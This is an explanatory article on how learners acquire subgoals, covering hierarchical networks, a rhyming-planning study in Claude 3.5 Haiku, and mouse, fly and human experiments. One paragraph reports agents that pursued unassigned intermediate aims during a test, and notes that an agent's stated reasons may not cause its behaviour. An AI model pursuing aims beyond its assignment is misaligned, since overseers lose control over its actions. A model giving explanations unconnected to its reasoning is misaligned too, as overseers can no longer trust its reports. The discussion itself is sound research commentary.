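The researchers built the metacontroller's two levels by designing the gate and the codes and deciding where to attach them. Only the subgoals that those levels use arose on their own in the flat network.

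More importantly, the recordings came from agents that already pursued subgoals. Their tasks required visiting colours in order, and they had learned to do this before the first network was trained on their behaviour. The network found a structure already present in its examples, much as the coffee network learned to add sugar from sequences in which the researchers had included that step. This is strong evidence that a network can acquire another system's subgoals without labels by learning to predict its behaviour, but it doesn't explain how the first system gets its subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution about the size of the advantage because they designed the environments to have this structure.

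### Language models

Large language models learn in much the same way. They start by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large amount of text. Most of that text was written by people who were trying to explain, persuade or finish a poem, so one would expect the models to pick up some of those goals. Kobayashi and colleagues mention earlier work in which probes could partly predict about four tokens ahead, a short distance compared with a journey across a maze.

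In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found clearer evidence in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Before it wrote the first word of the second line, the model's internal activity contained patterns for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". Normally it wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that pattern, it wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they inserted the pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

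Here the intermediate words changed to suit the new ending, so the planned word worked as an end-state for the line. The model would normally choose a word that rhymes, so the planned word also served a further purpose, which makes it a reasonable example of a small subgoal. But planning a line's last word in advance is far from having several levels of goals, and the model was trained on many couplets by people who planned their rhymes.

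The goals of language models that act as agents over many steps are harder to trace. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, described agents that pursued an intermediate aim nobody had assigned to them during a test. This can happen in at least two ways. Training may have given the model a lasting tendency to seek that kind of result, as when game-playing agents keep collecting keys they don't need. Or the model may have used general reasoning during the test to work out that the result would help with its assigned task, without having a stored goal of that kind.

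An agent may pursue an intermediate result because it has worked out that the result helps with its current task, or because training left it with a tendency to pursue it. Both can produce the same actions, so watching one episode cannot distinguish them. The agent's written explanation doesn't settle the question either, because the reason it gives may have played no part in causing its behaviour. It would be more informative to change the task so that the intermediate result no longer helps. If the agent notices the change, an aim it had worked out for that task should disappear, while a tendency left by training may persist.

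## Experiments on learned subgoals and action sequences in animals

Experimenters can make an intermediate result useless more easily for a mouse than for a language model. Shamash, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this in *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process* by removing an obstacle that mice had learned to run around. If the mice worked out their route from scratch each time, they should have stopped making the detour.

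### Running to an edge that has gone

The mice explored a round platform 92 cm across, with a shelter on one side and a 50 cm long wall across the middle. They received no food or training. Mice in such a place soon find the shelter and make trips out of it. On the way back, they sometimes dash from the far side of the platform straight to one end of the wall.

After 20 minutes, while the mouse was in the shelter, the researchers replaced the wall with a flat panel, opening a straight path to the shelter. When the mouse later wandered back to the far side, a loudspeaker above the platform played a crashing sound, and the mouse fled. The researchers scored the direction of each escape from 0 (towards the shelter) to 1 (towards the old edge) and counted anything above 0.65 as a run to the edge. In an earlier experiment without a wall, only about one escape in 20 had scored that high.

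To find out what the mice had to do to learn, the researchers interrupted particular runs during exploration. They had made neurons in the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, sensitive to light. When a mouse crossed an invisible line on its way to the left edge, a two-second train of light pulses through an optic fibre made it stop and turn. The mouse could still see the edge and reach it in other ways, such as walking along the wall.

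Each group had eight mice, and the table covers escapes on the left side, where the interruptions took place:

| What happened during exploration | Escapes | Share heading for the missing edge |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 26 | 42% |
| Runs to the edge interrupted | 23 | 13% |
| Two runs allowed, later ones interrupted | 23 | 65% |
| Runs from the edge to the shelter interrupted | 23 | 55% |
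| Runs to the edge interrupted only if they began in the threat zone | 19 | 63% |

The researchers compared groups with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels among the mice 10,000 times and count how often this produces a difference at least as large as the observed one. For the difference between 42% and 13%, this happened in 3% of shuffles (p = 0.03). The 42% was significantly higher than the share among mice that had never encountered a wall (p = 0.003), but the 13% was not (p = 0.2).

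These percentages are rough because each group had only eight mice. The four groups that learned range from 42% to 65%, a spread nearly as large as the gap between 42% and 13%. But the mice whose runs to the edge were interrupted also scored below the groups in the last two rows (p = 0.03 and p = 0.01), so more than one comparison supports the conclusion.

The mice that completed two runs before any were interrupted went to the edge more often than any other group, even though they experienced the same kind of interruption. The stimulation therefore did not simply teach mice to avoid the edge. One or two completed runs seem to be enough for learning.

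### Why the edge counts as a subgoal

Mice normally got from the edge to the shelter in about 2.5 seconds. When the researchers interrupted the second half of the journey, the median time rose to 29 seconds, but the mice still learned to use the edge. They therefore did not need the quick reward of reaching safety, as they might if they were just repeating a rewarded movement when frightened. They did need a shelter, since mice in an earlier experiment learned nothing about the edge when they explored the wall without one.

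Another explanation is that the edge had become a conditioned reinforcer, which strengthened the run that led to it. Shamash and colleagues accept that this fits the 55%. They doubt that it is the full explanation, partly because ordinary training with rewards takes tens of trials. But they acknowledge that a learner might learn very fast from certain actions, so the number of trials isn't decisive.

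The evidence about starting points is better. Mice in the last row of the table had completed runs to the edge only from an area beside the threat zone, but they later escaped to it from within the zone. Across 207 escapes in 40 sessions, mice were more likely to escape to the edge if they started further back from the wall's old position, but not if they started closer to where an earlier run had begun. Mice that were just in front of the wall's old position when the sound played ran directly to the shelter. The mice had therefore stored a place, along with some idea of which starting positions made it worth heading for, and could reach it by a path they had not practised.

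The edge fits the definition of a subgoal, because the mice steered towards it and had learned to do so only where it gave access to a shelter. They had also stored the subgoal rather than working it out afresh, since it persisted after the wall was removed. That persistence alone doesn't make the edge a final end, and the mice ran on to the shelter afterwards.

Nobody trained the mice to use the edge or rewarded them for reaching it. They came with a fear of sudden noise, an attraction to shelter, a sense of location and a tendency to run towards edges. This last tendency seems to account for much of the learning. A platform contains countless places that might be useful later, and a learner has no obvious reason to single one out. Dashing to edges narrows the options. Mice in the interrupted group explored the edge as much as the others did, but without the dash they did not learn to use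 it.

Shamash and colleagues also ran simulations to see what kind of learner would behave this way. They represented the platform as a grid of 118 open squares with eight possible moves from each, so a flat learner, which learns a value for every move from every square, had 944 values to learn. When the simulated trip wire blocked runs from the threat zone but not from nearby, flat agents learned winding routes around the invisible line, whereas the real mice ran straight across it. An agent that divided the platform into ten regions and learned only which region to go to next headed directly for the edge in 94% of runs. It could use practice from anywhere in a region, and with random exploration it needed about 2,500 steps to learn an escape route, compared with 45,000 for the flat agent.

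However, the researchers drew the ten regions by hand and gave the agent a built-in ability to walk in a straight line to any of them. An agent that grouped the squares into small overlapping tiles instead did no better than the flat agent. The simulation is a reason to think that mice use a coarse map with two levels of control, but how they would divide up the map is still an open question.

### How a sequence acquires a beginning and an end

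Mice dash to edges without training, but they press levers in a fixed order only if someone rewards them for it, so researchers can use such tasks to watch a routine form. In *Start/stop signals emerge in nigrostriatal circuits during sequence learning*, Jin and Costa (2010) recorded neural activity in circuits connecting the striatum and the substantia nigra as mice learned a sequence of actions. The striatum is a large structure beneath the cortex that helps to select actions, and the substantia nigra supplies it with dopamine.

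As the mice learned, some neurons began to fire specifically when the sequence started or stopped. Timing, movement speed and the value of the action did not explain this activity. When the researchers genetically altered the striatal circuits, the signals did not develop normally and the mice had trouble learning sequences. Other striatal neurons stay active, or go quiet, from the first press to the last. The brain thus seems to mark off a practised sequence as a unit, as expected of a subroutine.

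Mice can learn a sequence of two actions without being rewarded for the first. In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, untrained mice moved about freely, and the researchers stimulated dopamine release whenever a mouse had performed two particular actions in the right order, even if it did other things in between. The mice came to perform the sequence more often, some within five sessions. The researchers chose the sequence, but the mice had to discover which of their actions triggered the stimulation.

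### Adding and removing lever presses

Start and stop signals could occur in a simple chain in which each press triggers the next. Geddes, Li and Jin (2018), in *Optogenetic editing reveals the hierarchical organization of learned action sequences*, tested whether a learned sequence has more structure than that. Mice had to press the left lever twice and then the right lever twice to earn a food pellet, with no light or sound to show whether their presses were correct. After the mice had practiced for four weeks, the researchers stimulated neurons in the striatum for half a second at different points in the sequence, in a randomly chosen half of the trials. They targeted either the direct or the indirect pathway, two routes by which the striatum influences movement.

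| Time of stimulation | Direct pathway | Indirect pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first press | Start delayed | Left presses disappear, right presses follow at the usual time |
| After first left press | Extra left press, fewer right presses | Next left press disappears, right presses unchanged |
| After second left press | Extra left press, fewer right presses | No clear change |
| After first right press | No clear change | Next right press disappears, mouse checks for food |
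| After second right press | Extra right press | No clear change |

The mice skipped the left presses but still made the right ones on time, which would not have happened if each press simply triggered the next. In a longer sequence of three left and three right presses, a tenth-of-a-second pulse after the first press removed the remaining left presses, including those due well after the pulse had ended. The right presses again followed normally.

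The recordings are consistent with this. During the switch from left to right, 31% of task-related neurons in the indirect pathway fired, compared with 6% in the direct pathway. When the researchers destroyed neurons in the indirect pathway, mice switched between levers less often. Destroying neurons in the direct pathway made it hard for mice to start the sequence.

The order of learning was also slightly odd. If value spreads backwards from the reward, as in the coffee example, a learner should master the fourth press first, then the third, the second and the first. The mice learned the fourth press and then the third, but they learned the first before the second, so the beginning of a sequence apparently has some special status.

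### Nested routines without nested goals

The review *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* presents the lever experiment as a demonstration of hierarchical structure. That is fair if "hierarchical" means nested routines, since the stimulation could change a single press or remove a whole block while leaving the next block intact.

The contents of the upper level are less clear. A timer running alongside the presses could explain several of the results. It would start the right presses at the usual moment whether or not the left ones had happened, and an extra left press would leave less time for the right presses. The upper neurons in Paine and Tani's maze robots worked much like such a timer. The experiment also doesn't rule out a recurrent network like the one that made coffee.

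There is little sign of nested goals. A mouse steering towards the state "two left presses done" should have gone back to the left lever when the stimulation made it miss those presses. Instead it carried on with the right lever, even though two right presses earn nothing without the left ones. The stimulation may have acted as a false signal that the left presses were complete, so this doesn't prove that no such state exists. A better test would be to move or jam a lever and see whether the mouse finds another way to complete that part of the task.

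Researchers have since studied how cortex and striatum control sequences. *The Contribution of Premotor Cortico-Striatal Projections to the Execution of Serial Order Sequences* reports that inhibiting neurons in the lateral striatum impaired both starting and carrying out the sequence in another task with two blocks of presses. In *Asymmetric cortical projections to striatal direct and indirect pathways distinctly control actions*, mice pressed a lever eight times for a reward. Stimulating the cortical neurons that connect to the direct pathway made them press faster, while stimulating those that connect to the indirect pathway had no clear effect. *Motor cortex somatostatin interneurons adaptively shape the structure of action sequences* reports that silencing a class of inhibitory neurons in the motor cortex made mice press more often and less efficiently. These last two experiments help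 identify where the brain controls a sequence, but they cannot show whether the sequence is divided into blocks, because the mice only repeated one action.

### A sequence that flies don't have to learn

The mice needed weeks of rewarded practice. Geddes and colleagues also bred mice that lacked NMDA receptors in the striatum. These receptors help connections between neurons change, and the mice without them made no progress in four weeks. Some animals produce nested sequences without such training. A fruit fly covered in dust usually cleans its head first, then its abdomen and wings. While cleaning one part, it alternates between sweeping off dust and rubbing its legs together to clean them.

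In 2014, Andrew Seeds, Julie Simpson and colleagues artificially activated the neurons for different cleaning movements in fruit flies. When they activated two movements at once, the one that normally comes earlier tended to suppress the later one. They proposed that dust triggers all the movements together, and that the strongest suppresses the others until its part of the body is clean and the next strongest takes over.

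This arrangement of routines is largely inherited and needs no stored list of steps. The order comes from competition, as it seems to in the Sokoban network. The arrangement also copes with some disturbance, since the fly can return to cleaning its head if it gets dusty again. Evolution can therefore produce useful sequences with a fairly simple rule, but a fly cannot use this cleaning rule to learn a new sequence of lever presses.

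### Keeping track of progress towards several goals

An animal that pursues a goal in stages needs some way to track its progress. Vandaele, Ottenheimer and Janak (2021), in *Dorsomedial Striatal Activity Tracks Completion of Behavioral Sequences in Rats*, trained rats to press a lever at least five times before checking for food. The pattern of activity across neurons in part of the striatum changed gradually during the sequence, and the researchers could use it to tell how far along the rats were.

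Five presses always involve much the same movements, so it is hard to separate progress through the sequence from movement. El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, separated the two by having mice visit four places in a small maze in a fixed order, a, b, c, d and then a again. Each place gave the same water reward, but only when its turn came. The researchers kept changing which four places gave water, but the task was always a loop of four.

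With experience, the mice learned that each task followed a loop. On the first trial of a new task, they had never gone from d to a, yet they took the shortest path there more often than chance would predict. They were also less likely to return to a from b or c, before reaching d.

In the medial frontal cortex, 74% of the neurons responded to how far the mouse had progressed towards its next reward. One neuron might fire early in each journey and another just before arrival, whatever the route. These firing patterns stretched or shrank with the length of the journey, so the neurons weren't simply tracking time or distance.

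El-Gaby and colleagues found no separate set of neurons representing progress through the loop as a whole. They propose instead that groups of neurons act as memory buffers. For example, a particular neuron might fire one and a half stages after a mouse visits a certain place. In a loop of four stages, the mouse is due back there two and a half stages later. When the neuron fired more strongly, the mouse was more likely to return, sometimes tens of seconds later, even after the researchers accounted for its previous ten choices. Many such buffers running together could hold the whole upcoming route.

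The effect is real but modest. The researchers used some tasks to estimate a neuron's delay after its preferred place, then checked the estimate against a task they had left out. In that task, 39% of the relevant neurons kept the same delay, compared with 25% expected by chance. The researchers also predicted choices from natural variation in neural activity, but they did not alter the activity to test whether the choices would change.

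More importantly for the question of subgoals, every stop gave water, so a mouse had reason to go to b even if b led nowhere. The experiment shows that mice can organise several goals into a reusable order, and that their brains use similar signals for approaching each one, but none of these goals was a means to a further end. If only the fourth place gave water, the same kind of recordings could show whether the first three acquire progress signals of their own.

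### Finding a route without subgoals

Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, studied journeys that mice might complete with or without subgoals. The maze had 36 small towers joined by removable walkways. A light marked the tower that would give water. The next trial began at that tower with a different one lit, so a mouse could not rely on a single practised route.

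The shortest path often led away from the light at first. The researchers generated 170,000 mazes by computer and picked two in which following the shortest path and heading straight for the light often required different choices. On their first day in each of the two, mice that had practised in other mazes chose the shortest path more often than chance where these choices differed.

The researchers then fitted a model to the choices of eight mice. It gives each available move a preference,

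A = β₁ × (reduction in straight-line distance) + β₂ × (reduction in path distance) + β₃ × (1 unless the move is a U-turn)

and the probability of a move is e^A divided by the sum of e^A over all available moves. The weights β show how much each influence matters, and the first two can change with experience of the maze. Path distance had much more influence than straight-line distance. Simulated mice that followed the model improved at nearly the same rate as the real ones.

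This model has no subgoals. A mouse that knows which neighbouring tower is closer to the goal can go there, then choose the next tower in the same way. The behaviour reported so far therefore doesn't require subgoals, even though the mice made long detours and knew a good deal about the maze.

But the model takes the path distances as given, whereas the mice had to work them out, and might have done so by planning from one important junction to the next. Pereira and colleagues did not compare their model with one that included such junctions. All the versions they tested used the same three influences and differed only in how experience changed those influences. They leave the mechanism open, and suggest adding several goals per journey to make the task hierarchical.

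Their data would be a good place to look for subgoals. The same junctions lie on the way to many towers, and in the calculations of Solway and colleagues, this kind of reuse makes a bottleneck state worth storing. Researchers could use the 59,651 recorded journeys to check whether mice pause at these junctions or take a slightly longer route to pass through one.

Mice can sometimes navigate without a familiar intermediate point. Xu, Girardi-Schappo and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*, taught mice to find food at two places in an open arena, always starting from the same entrance. On a later trial without food, the mice went directly from one place to the other, although they had never practised that path. The frightened mice on the platform also had a clear path to the shelter, but many ran first to where the edge had been. The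 urgency of escape may make animals less flexible, but Shamash and colleagues note that rats and mice also tend to prefer familiar routes to new shortcuts when looking for rewards.

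## Experiments on how people divide tasks and value intermediate results

Researchers can only infer a frightened mouse's goal, but they can give a person a goal and ask which places matter on the way. In experiments with people, they have studied where people put subgoals when they aren't given any, and whether the brain registers progress towards a subgoal separately from progress towards the overall goal.

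### Choosing a bus stop

Solway and colleagues taught 40 adults the layout of an imaginary town with ten locations. Participants never saw a map. A program highlighted the icon of one location at a time, and they had to pick out its three neighbours from the other icons. After 40 to 55 minutes, they learned that they would make deliveries between random locations and earn points for taking the fewest steps. Before starting, they had to choose a place for a bus stop, which they could then reach in one step from anywhere in town.

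The town had two halves joined by a bottleneck, and the two locations at the bottleneck were the best places for the stop. Every location had three neighbours and came up about equally often in training, so nothing else made these two stand out. After adjustment for chance, participants picked one of the two as their first choice 4.4 times as often as one of the other eight.

*Divide and Conquer* (Diuk, Schapiro and colleagues, 2013), a review of this and related experiments, adds that 23 of the 40 participants could draw an accurate map afterwards. Eighteen of those 23 had chosen a bottleneck location (78%, compared with 20% expected by chance). If they had chosen at random, the probability of 18 or more choosing a bottleneck would be about three in a billion.

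In an earlier version, participants made deliveries from the start and could move the bus stop after every five. They too tended to choose the bottleneck, but they had passed through it more often than through other places. They could therefore have relied on how often they had visited it, as McGovern and Barto's method does, or on the connections between states, as other methods do. People in the later version chose the stop before they had travelled anywhere, so they must have used the connections.

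The researchers supplied the town and a reason to care about short routes, and participants worked out where the bottleneck was. But a bus stop at the bottleneck saves steps even for a traveller who never plans in stages, so choosing that location doesn't prove that people use the bottleneck as a subgoal.

### Thinking of the bottleneck first

Two further experiments looked at planning without mentioning bus stops. The researchers wanted to know how people use a bottleneck they already know about, so they occasionally showed participants a map of the town, which had 19 locations. In the first of these experiments, ten people sometimes had to click on every location along a shortest route, in any order. They tended to click on the bottleneck first, and they also tended to choose it when they had to name just one location on the route.

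In the other experiment, 21 people saw a start, a destination and a third place, and had to say whether their route would pass through the third place. They were right 98% of the time, and they answered faster when the third place was the bottleneck than when it was next to the bottleneck. A further analysis ruled out the explanation that they were faster because the bottleneck had come up more often in the questions.

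Starting with the bottleneck helps a planner with a poor memory. Botvinick and Weinstein simulated planners that have a 10% chance of losing their place at each imagined step. Such a planner completes a 20-step plan only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). If it can jump straight to the expected end of a familiar routine, the same plan might take three imagined steps, which it completes about 73% of the time. To make that jump, it needs to know only where the routine ends, how long it takes, and what rewards and penalties it brings along the way.

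Solway and colleagues also tested 35 people on the Tower of Hanoi, with coloured beads in place of disks of different sizes. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one crossing a single boundary between the regions of the best hierarchy and the other crossing two. If people plan from region to region and remembering subgoals takes effort, they should prefer the first. Seventeen people chose the first more often, and seven chose the second more often. A split at least this uneven in that direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so the evidence is fairly weak. Crossing a boundary also means moving the bead that corresponds to the largest disk, so people might just prefer to move that bead, the most awkward one, as seldom as possible.

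### Boundaries without a goal

People can find such boundaries even when they aren't trying to reach a destination. Diuk and colleagues describe an experiment by Anna Schapiro and others in which participants watched a stream of pictures for 35 minutes and judged whether each was rotated. The order of the pictures was irrelevant to this task but, unknown to the participants, followed a random walk through 15 pictures arranged in three clusters of five, with only a few links between clusters.

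The researchers then asked participants to press a key at natural breaks in the stream. They were more likely to press when the stream moved from one cluster to another. This held even in stretches where no picture occurred twice, so participants weren't simply reacting to a picture they hadn't seen for a while. In a separate brain-imaging experiment, pictures from the same cluster produced more similar activity in parts of the left frontal and temporal lobes than pictures from different clusters did.

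Participants learned where one cluster ended and the next began just by seeing which pictures followed which, without any reward for it. A learner could therefore notice the midpoint of a long task before first succeeding at it. Wayfarer gets its options from similar information. But a boundary is only a candidate for a subgoal, and nobody in this experiment had to try to reach one.

### How tasks and rewards move the boundaries

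People divide places into groups based on more than the connections between them. In *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020) propose a model in which people assume that places belong to hidden clusters and infer the clusters from experience. In this model, places in the same cluster tend to have more connections with each other and similar rewards, and tasks more often start and end within one cluster than cross between two.

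A small example shows how tasks alone can create a division. Suppose ten places form a ring, which has no bottleneck, and someone is considering two ways of cutting it into halves. They expect a journey within a half to be twice as likely as one between halves. They make ten journeys. All ten stay within a half under the first division, but five cross between halves under the second. These journeys are therefore 2⁵, or 32, times as likely under the first division, although the ring's layout gives no reason to prefer either.

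Tomov and colleagues tested such predictions in eight experiments. People given different tasks formed different clusters, even where the connections between places suggested none. These clusters then helped or hindered people on new tasks, depending on whether the clusters suited the new routes. Both results also occurred when participants could see the whole layout, so mistakes about which places were connected cannot explain them. People also expected places in the same cluster to have similar rewards, and differences in reward alone could create clusters that changed how people planned.

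A planner that groups places and thinks first about the groups needs much less memory. Tomov and colleagues calculate that a good hierarchy nine levels deep would reduce the memory needed to plan among a billion places from about a billion units to about 19. But the groups leave out detail, which predictably harms performance on some new tasks. If a direct path between two places doesn't appear in the coarse map, the planner will take a longer route through a third group.

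Solway and colleagues built the towns in their experiments around a clear bottleneck, where several theories predict the same choice. Correa, Ho and colleagues, whose theory accounts for the effort of planning, compared the theories on a more varied set of problems, testing 806 people on 30 randomly sampled graphs. Their theory matched people's choices of subgoals better than the criteria of Solway and colleagues and of Tomov and colleagues did. A simple rule that their theory helps to justify, choosing the place with the highest betweenness, matched best.

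Betweenness counts how many of the shortest routes between other places pass through a given place. In a row of five places, the middle one lies between four pairs, its two neighbours between three pairs each, and the ends between none. The rule picks the middle place as a subgoal even in a corridor with no rooms or doorways. This suggests that people don't need separate clusters to find a subgoal, although it doesn't show how they estimate betweenness. They might imagine a few journeys and notice which place they pass through most often.

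### A package that jumps

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a subgoal has its own pseudo-reward and its own prediction errors. These errors are hard to detect because progress toward a subgoal is usually also progress toward the final goal. Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two with a simple video game. The player steers a truck with a joystick, first to a package and then to a house. On some trials the package jumps to another place before the truck reaches it.

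Suppose that the truck is 5 steps from the package and the package is 6 steps from the house, so the whole trip takes 11. The theory predicts different errors for different jumps:

| Steps to package after the jump | Steps from package to house | Whole trip | Error about the delivery | Error about the package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 8 | Positive | None |
| 5 | 9 | 14 | Negative | None |
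| 2 | 9 | 11 | None | Positive |
| 8 | 3 | 11 | None | Negative |
| 5 | 6 | 11 | None | None |

If each step multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9, the fourth jump leaves the value of the delivery at 0.9¹¹, or 0.31, but lowers the value of reaching the package from 0.9⁵ to 0.9⁸, or from 0.59 to 0.43. A flat learner that tracks only the value of the delivery should react no more to this jump than to the fifth, in which the package moves but both distances stay the same.

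The researchers first recorded electrical activity from the scalps of nine people, who made an average of 190 deliveries each and earned 10 cents per delivery. Between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after a jump, the voltage at the top of the head was more negative when the jump took the package further away than when it left both distances unchanged. Bad news about ordinary rewards produces a similar signal, though that signal usually peaks earlier.

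Next, 30 other people played the game in a brain scanner. The further the package had moved from the truck, the more active the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex became. This region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes also responds to unexpectedly poor rewards. The correlation remained after the researchers accounted for how far the package had travelled across the screen. Activity also rose in the habenula, a small structure thought to suppress dopamine neurons, and in the right amygdala. Another 14 people saw jumps that brought the package closer. Their right nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, became more active in proportion to the predicted positive error, but the left one did not.

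### Why the package is a subgoal

People might show these signals simply because they enjoy picking up packages. A flat learner rewarded for the package as well as the house would also react to the jumps. To test this, the researchers gave 22 people a choice between two packages at different distances. Someone who found the pickup rewarding in itself should have preferred the package closer to the truck, because they would get that reward sooner.

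The length of the whole trip strongly affected participants' choices, while the distance to the package had no detectable effect. This was also true when the two trips were nearly equal in length. The result fits the two-level scheme, in which pseudo-reward plays no part in choices at the upper level. Reaching the package is therefore a subgoal, and there is no sign that participants valued it as an end in itself.

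Other explanations are harder to exclude, including that the jumps attract attention. But Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues found that jumps of either kind produced a positive voltage, not a negative one, when compared with a package that stayed put. Brain regions known to be involved in shifting attention responded to jumps in general, but their response did not vary with the size of the predicted error. The negative voltage also remained after the researchers accounted for how accurately and quickly people responded.

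The analysis assumes that players immediately know both distances. A player who saw that the package was further away before noticing that it was now closer to the house might briefly think that the whole trip had become longer. The brain's response would then be an ordinary error about the delivery, based on a hasty estimate. The samples were also small. Because the instructions told players to fetch the package, the game can't show how people discover that something is worth fetching.

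### Learning at two levels at once

Players already knew how to fetch and deliver, so the game didn't test whether errors about a subgoal help people learn. Diuk and colleagues describe a gambling task that did involve learning. On each of 120 trials, 28 people chose one of two casinos and saw a target number of points. They then played two of the casino's four slot machines, whose average payouts slowly changed. Players won 10 cents if their total points from both machines reached the target, and lost 10 cents otherwise.

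The second machine's result can be good at one level and bad at the other. Suppose the target is 5, the first machine pays 4, and the second, which usually pays 3, pays only 1. The second machine has paid less than expected, but the total reaches the target, so the player wins in the casino. A learner with two levels should use the prediction error for the machine to decide which machines to play, and the prediction error for the casino to decide which casino to enter.

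The researchers designed the task so that the two errors were uncorrelated. Activity in the ventral striatum correlated with both, even though they occurred at the same moment. A model with two levels also predicted people's choices better than the alternatives the researchers tried. These results are good evidence that the brain can keep track of more than one kind of error at once, whereas early accounts of dopamine assumed a single error signal. They are weaker evidence of a subgoal, because a person who valued points and money separately would also have two errors.

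An instruction can apparently make an otherwise meaningless outcome rewarding. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (2022), Samuel McDougle and colleagues had people learn from unfamiliar pictures that counted as success only because the experiment made them the goal. The pictures substituted for ordinary rewards and produced reward-like activity in circuits associated with dopamine. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, which helps people keep goals in mind, seemed to influence this response.

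Evolution can't encode in a genome every picture that might someday count as success, but it could produce a brain that uses a current goal in place of a reward. But the participants got the goal from someone else, and they presumably had their own reasons to cooperate.

### Where credit goes when a learned part stops working

A stock of routines is useful only if people can reuse the routines in new tasks without ruining them. A cook who finds salt in a sugar bowl should learn that this kitchen keeps salt there, but should still add sugar the usual way in other kitchens. Li, Xia and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Credit assignment in hierarchical option transfer*, using a task in which participants saw two shapes in turn. For each shape, they pressed keys until they found the correct one of four. The correct key for the second shape depended on the first shape, and the rules changed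 between blocks of trials.

Participants first learned two sets of rules. Near the end of this stage they needed about 1.3 presses for the second shape, compared with 2.5 by chance. The next block kept some parts of one set and changed either two or four of its rules. At first people tried the old responses, and they needed 0.30 more presses than before. When the original rules returned, the researchers found no drop in performance. People had apparently stored the changed rules separately and left the old ones intact. Changing four rules did not hurt performance more than changing two.

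The new set did not last as well. In a later block with changed rules, people who had practised exactly those rules did no better than people who had practised a different set of changed rules. Both groups did better than in their first block with changed rules, probably because they had learned that the rules could change.

Li and colleagues compared these results with a model that starts each new situation by choosing between its existing options and a fresh one. The probability of a fresh one is

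γ/(γ + n)

where n is the number of situations met so far and γ, which here has nothing to do with discounting, sets how readily the model starts again. For the second shape, they set γ to 20. The probability of a fresh option then falls from about 62% in the first changed block to about 50% in the later one. The model therefore predicts that people facing a new set of rules late in the experiment should have more trouble, which they did not.

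People seem to adjust how readily they start over, while the model's designers set its readiness by hand, along with eight other settings. The result also applies only to people who learned the task well, because Li and colleagues tested 412 students and excluded 184, mostly for not learning the first rules well enough.

### What adults bring to the laboratory

The participants in these experiments already knew about towns, deliveries and bus routes, could follow instructions, and had spent years planning journeys. Their speed in finding a bottleneck or adopting a package as a subgoal might therefore come from a general ability to form subgoals, earlier practice with similar problems, or both.

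Diuk and colleagues suggest several possible origins. Some simple movements that children build on may be innate, as some longer sequences in other animals seem to be, such as grooming in rodents. Developmental psychologists have proposed that children gradually acquire skills and combine them into larger ones. Inherited curiosity might also play a part. None of the experiments on towns and packages can distinguish between these possibilities.

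The picture stream is a better starting point, because finding its boundaries requires no goal and hardly any instructions. Infants can find boundaries in speech, too. Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport reported in *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants* (1996) that babies could pick out three-syllable units from a continuous stream of made-up speech after only two minutes, guided only by which syllables tended to follow which. The ability to find units in a sequence appears well before children can follow instructions, but hearing where a unit ends is much simpler than choosing that point as a goal.

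## Whether a learned subgoal becomes an end in itself

A coffee drinker who gives up hot drinks may stop boiling water because she did it only to make coffee. If she continues, the sight of the kettle may be triggering a habit, or boiling water may have become an end in itself.

An experiment can distinguish a habit from a final end only if it removes the outcome's value and also tests whether the animal or agent will find a new way to reach the intermediate result, and few experiments do both.

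### How a signal gains value and loses it

The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that a click that used to come with food could keep an animal pressing a lever when no food arrived, as *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* recounts. The click had become a conditioned reinforcer, and the prediction error introduced earlier explains how this can happen. After each step, the learner changes the value of the state it has just left:

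V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate, α, determines how far each error moves the value. Suppose a light comes on, a click sounds, and the animal then goes to a tray and finds food worth 1. Let α be 0.5, and ignore discounting.

| | Value of light | Value of click | Value of tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 trial with food | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After 2 trials | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
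| After 3 trials | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| After very many trials | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Food stops: after 1 trial | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| After 2 trials | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After 3 trials | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| After 10 trials | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

On the first trial, only the tray gains value. On the second, the click leads to a tray worth 0.5, so the click gains half of that, and on the third the light starts to gain. When the food stops, the loss spreads backwards in the same way, and this is called extinction. A smaller α slows both processes but doesn't change where they end. (In animals, Dayan notes, researchers had trouble detecting the backward movement of the prediction error until very recently.)

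This learner changes the value of a state only when it passes through that state. If the click sounds ten times without the light and the tray is always empty, the click's value falls to 0.01 while the light's stays at 1. If the food makes the animal ill in a different cage, all three values stay at 1 until the animal meets the signals again, so it may still work for a click that leads to nothing it wants.

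### Hull, Allport and curiosity

Psychologists disagreed about such acquired motives long before anyone wrote down this learning rule. Clark Hull held that all motivation comes from primary drives, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, or from motives an animal learns through their connection with those drives. In his theory, as Singh and colleagues summarise it, whatever reduces a bodily need is rewarding, and a neutral stimulus that accompanies the reward becomes rewarding too. An acquired motive should therefore fade once the connection ends, as the click does in the table.

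In 1937, Gordon Allport argued that a motive can persist after the motive that first gave rise to it is gone, which he called functional autonomy. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea after he has retired with plenty of money. On Allport's view, this longing no longer depends on the need to earn a living, and there is no reason to expect it to fade.

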